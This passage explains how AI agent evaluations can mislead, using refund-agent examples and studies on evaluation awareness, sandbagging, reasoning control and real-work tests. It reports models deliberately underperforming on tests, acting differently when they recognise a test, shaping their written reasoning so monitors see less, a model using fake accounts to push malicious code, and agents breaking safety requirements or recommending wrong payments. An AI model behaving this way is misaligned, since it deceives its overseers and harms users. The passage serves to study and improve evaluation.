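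Scoring can also leave out harm. UA.News reports that about 10% of ShellBench attempts with generally correct results still broke at least one safety requirement. In a bill-paying task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect payments in 40.3% of cases. A shop that checked only whether each customer received the right refund would not notice if an agent also revealed another customer's bank details.

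### Models that recognise a test

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. A model can consider this and still act as it otherwise would, so the 96% figure does not measure how often the test changed its behaviour.

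Anthropic uses a narrower measure. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each record of a test, and a judge scores the record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's awareness of the test is connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic hardly estimates in which direction, or by how much, awareness changes the behaviour.

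Without such an estimate, the possible error is large. Suppose a model's awareness that it is being tested shapes its choice in 43 of 100 runs, and it does nothing harmful in any of those 43. In the other 57 runs it does something harmful twice, so the test rate is 2%. Without that awareness, the model might have behaved just as well in the 43 runs, or it might have done harm in all of them. The rate without awareness could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 45%.

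Testers would like to compare runs in which the model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, a set of 100 contains only four in which it doesn't. Even if the model behaved perfectly in all four, its failure rate could still be as high as 53% under the zero-failure bound. Those four runs may also involve unusual scenarios. More realistic tests would help, and so would evidence that the model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Recognising tests would not make such a model's results misleading.

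Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in AISI's and Anthropic's investigations of the July incident, but the two organizations disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Users should see the improvement too if it came from training, but they may see little of it if it came from awareness of the test.

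### Underperformance on purpose

A model that recognises a test may also do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. Financial Express reports that OpenAI found examples of this in its tests of GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI said this doesn't mean the model routinely deceives users.

When a model sandbags, a success still shows that it can succeed in that setting, so the lower bound on its best rate still holds. Its failures, however many there are, lose their value as evidence of what it can't do, because it wasn't trying. In the formula for a failed search, sandbagging lowers *d*.

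To check whether a model is holding back on a test, evaluators can compare its score with its results on related tasks and with what people see it do in ordinary use. They can test whether its performance changes when the apparent consequences of a high score change, and whether a little further training produces a sudden improvement that the training itself can't explain. They also look for signs of holding back in the model's written reasoning and internal activity.

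Written reasoning is becoming a weaker check on models. In a test with more than 13,000 tasks, OpenAI instructed models to modify their reasoning. For reasoning of about a thousand tokens, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. A model that can control its reasoning doesn't necessarily use that ability to mislead, but evaluators have less reason to assume that its innocent-looking reasoning is complete.

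METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because a company that detects and reports obvious cheating would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. If a future model showed far less of it, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. On this view, Gray Swan's 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra may reflect the model's good behaviour or a weakness in the test. METR thinks that testing before release can't settle such questions, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

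### Trying to automate Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. People grade the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the first study. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Hong and colleagues stress that the models still failed the tasks at this level, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it.

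*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a second study from November, again found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

An agent can average 82% without finishing any work to the standard expected of an employee, who has to get nearly everything right. If a task had ten criteria and the agent met each with probability 0.82, independently of the others, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. With probability 0.65, it would do so 1.3% of the time. Real criteria are not independent or equally hard. Hong and colleagues found, for example, that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

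### OpenAI's researchers and their agents

OpenAI's figures come from work its researchers gave to agents, so they directly describe performance in use. But the company warned that part of the rise from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours may be due to a change in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026).

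A change in the mix of delegated tasks could in principle explain the whole rise in the success rate. Suppose agents succeed in 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, and neither rate changes. If 26% of the delegated tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the routine share to 72%, the overall rate becomes 46%. Researchers may instead delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents, in which case the figures would understate the improvement. To separate changes in the agents from changes in the task mix, OpenAI would have to give old and new agents the same tasks.

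From August to October, agents succeeded in 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

Yet the researchers value these agents highly. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 in an internal survey would rather work with OpenAI's latest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. In another survey, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. An agent that fails more than half of its longer tasks can still be very useful if someone can quickly recognise and discard the failures.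 That safeguard doesn't work for refunds, because a shop can't discard a payment it has already made to the wrong person.

### Whether the benchmarks have failed

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores overstate how well models do real work. Designers often build benchmarks to compare new models with old ones, not models with people. They favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train their models for the test. In the November result, two models tied on an index but were 17 points apart at work, so a benchmark may not even rank the leading models correctly for a particular employer. But with as few tasks as the October study had, some of that gap could be luck.

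Benchmarks and evidence from work both show that agents are improving. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. The Decoder reported in mid-2026 that the share of projects in which the best agent's work was at least as good as the professional's rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. These projects are hard to grade automatically, so ease of grading can't explain that increase.

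Epoch's studies are also tests, and their scores are lower bounds on what the same models could do with a better set-up. The choice of tasks also makes the models look weaker. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If testers remove each task that models learn to do, the remaining tasks will always make models look unable to do the job.

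The results are therefore a good reason not to treat a benchmark average as the chance that an employer would accept the work, but a much weaker reason to doubt that models are improving. The shop can better estimate its agent's success rate in use by giving the agent a random sample of past refund requests, with the tools and instructions it will have in the job, and asking staff to judge each complete result. Past requests don't show what customers would have said to the agent instead of to a person, so the shop will still have to check a sample of new cases after the agent starts work.
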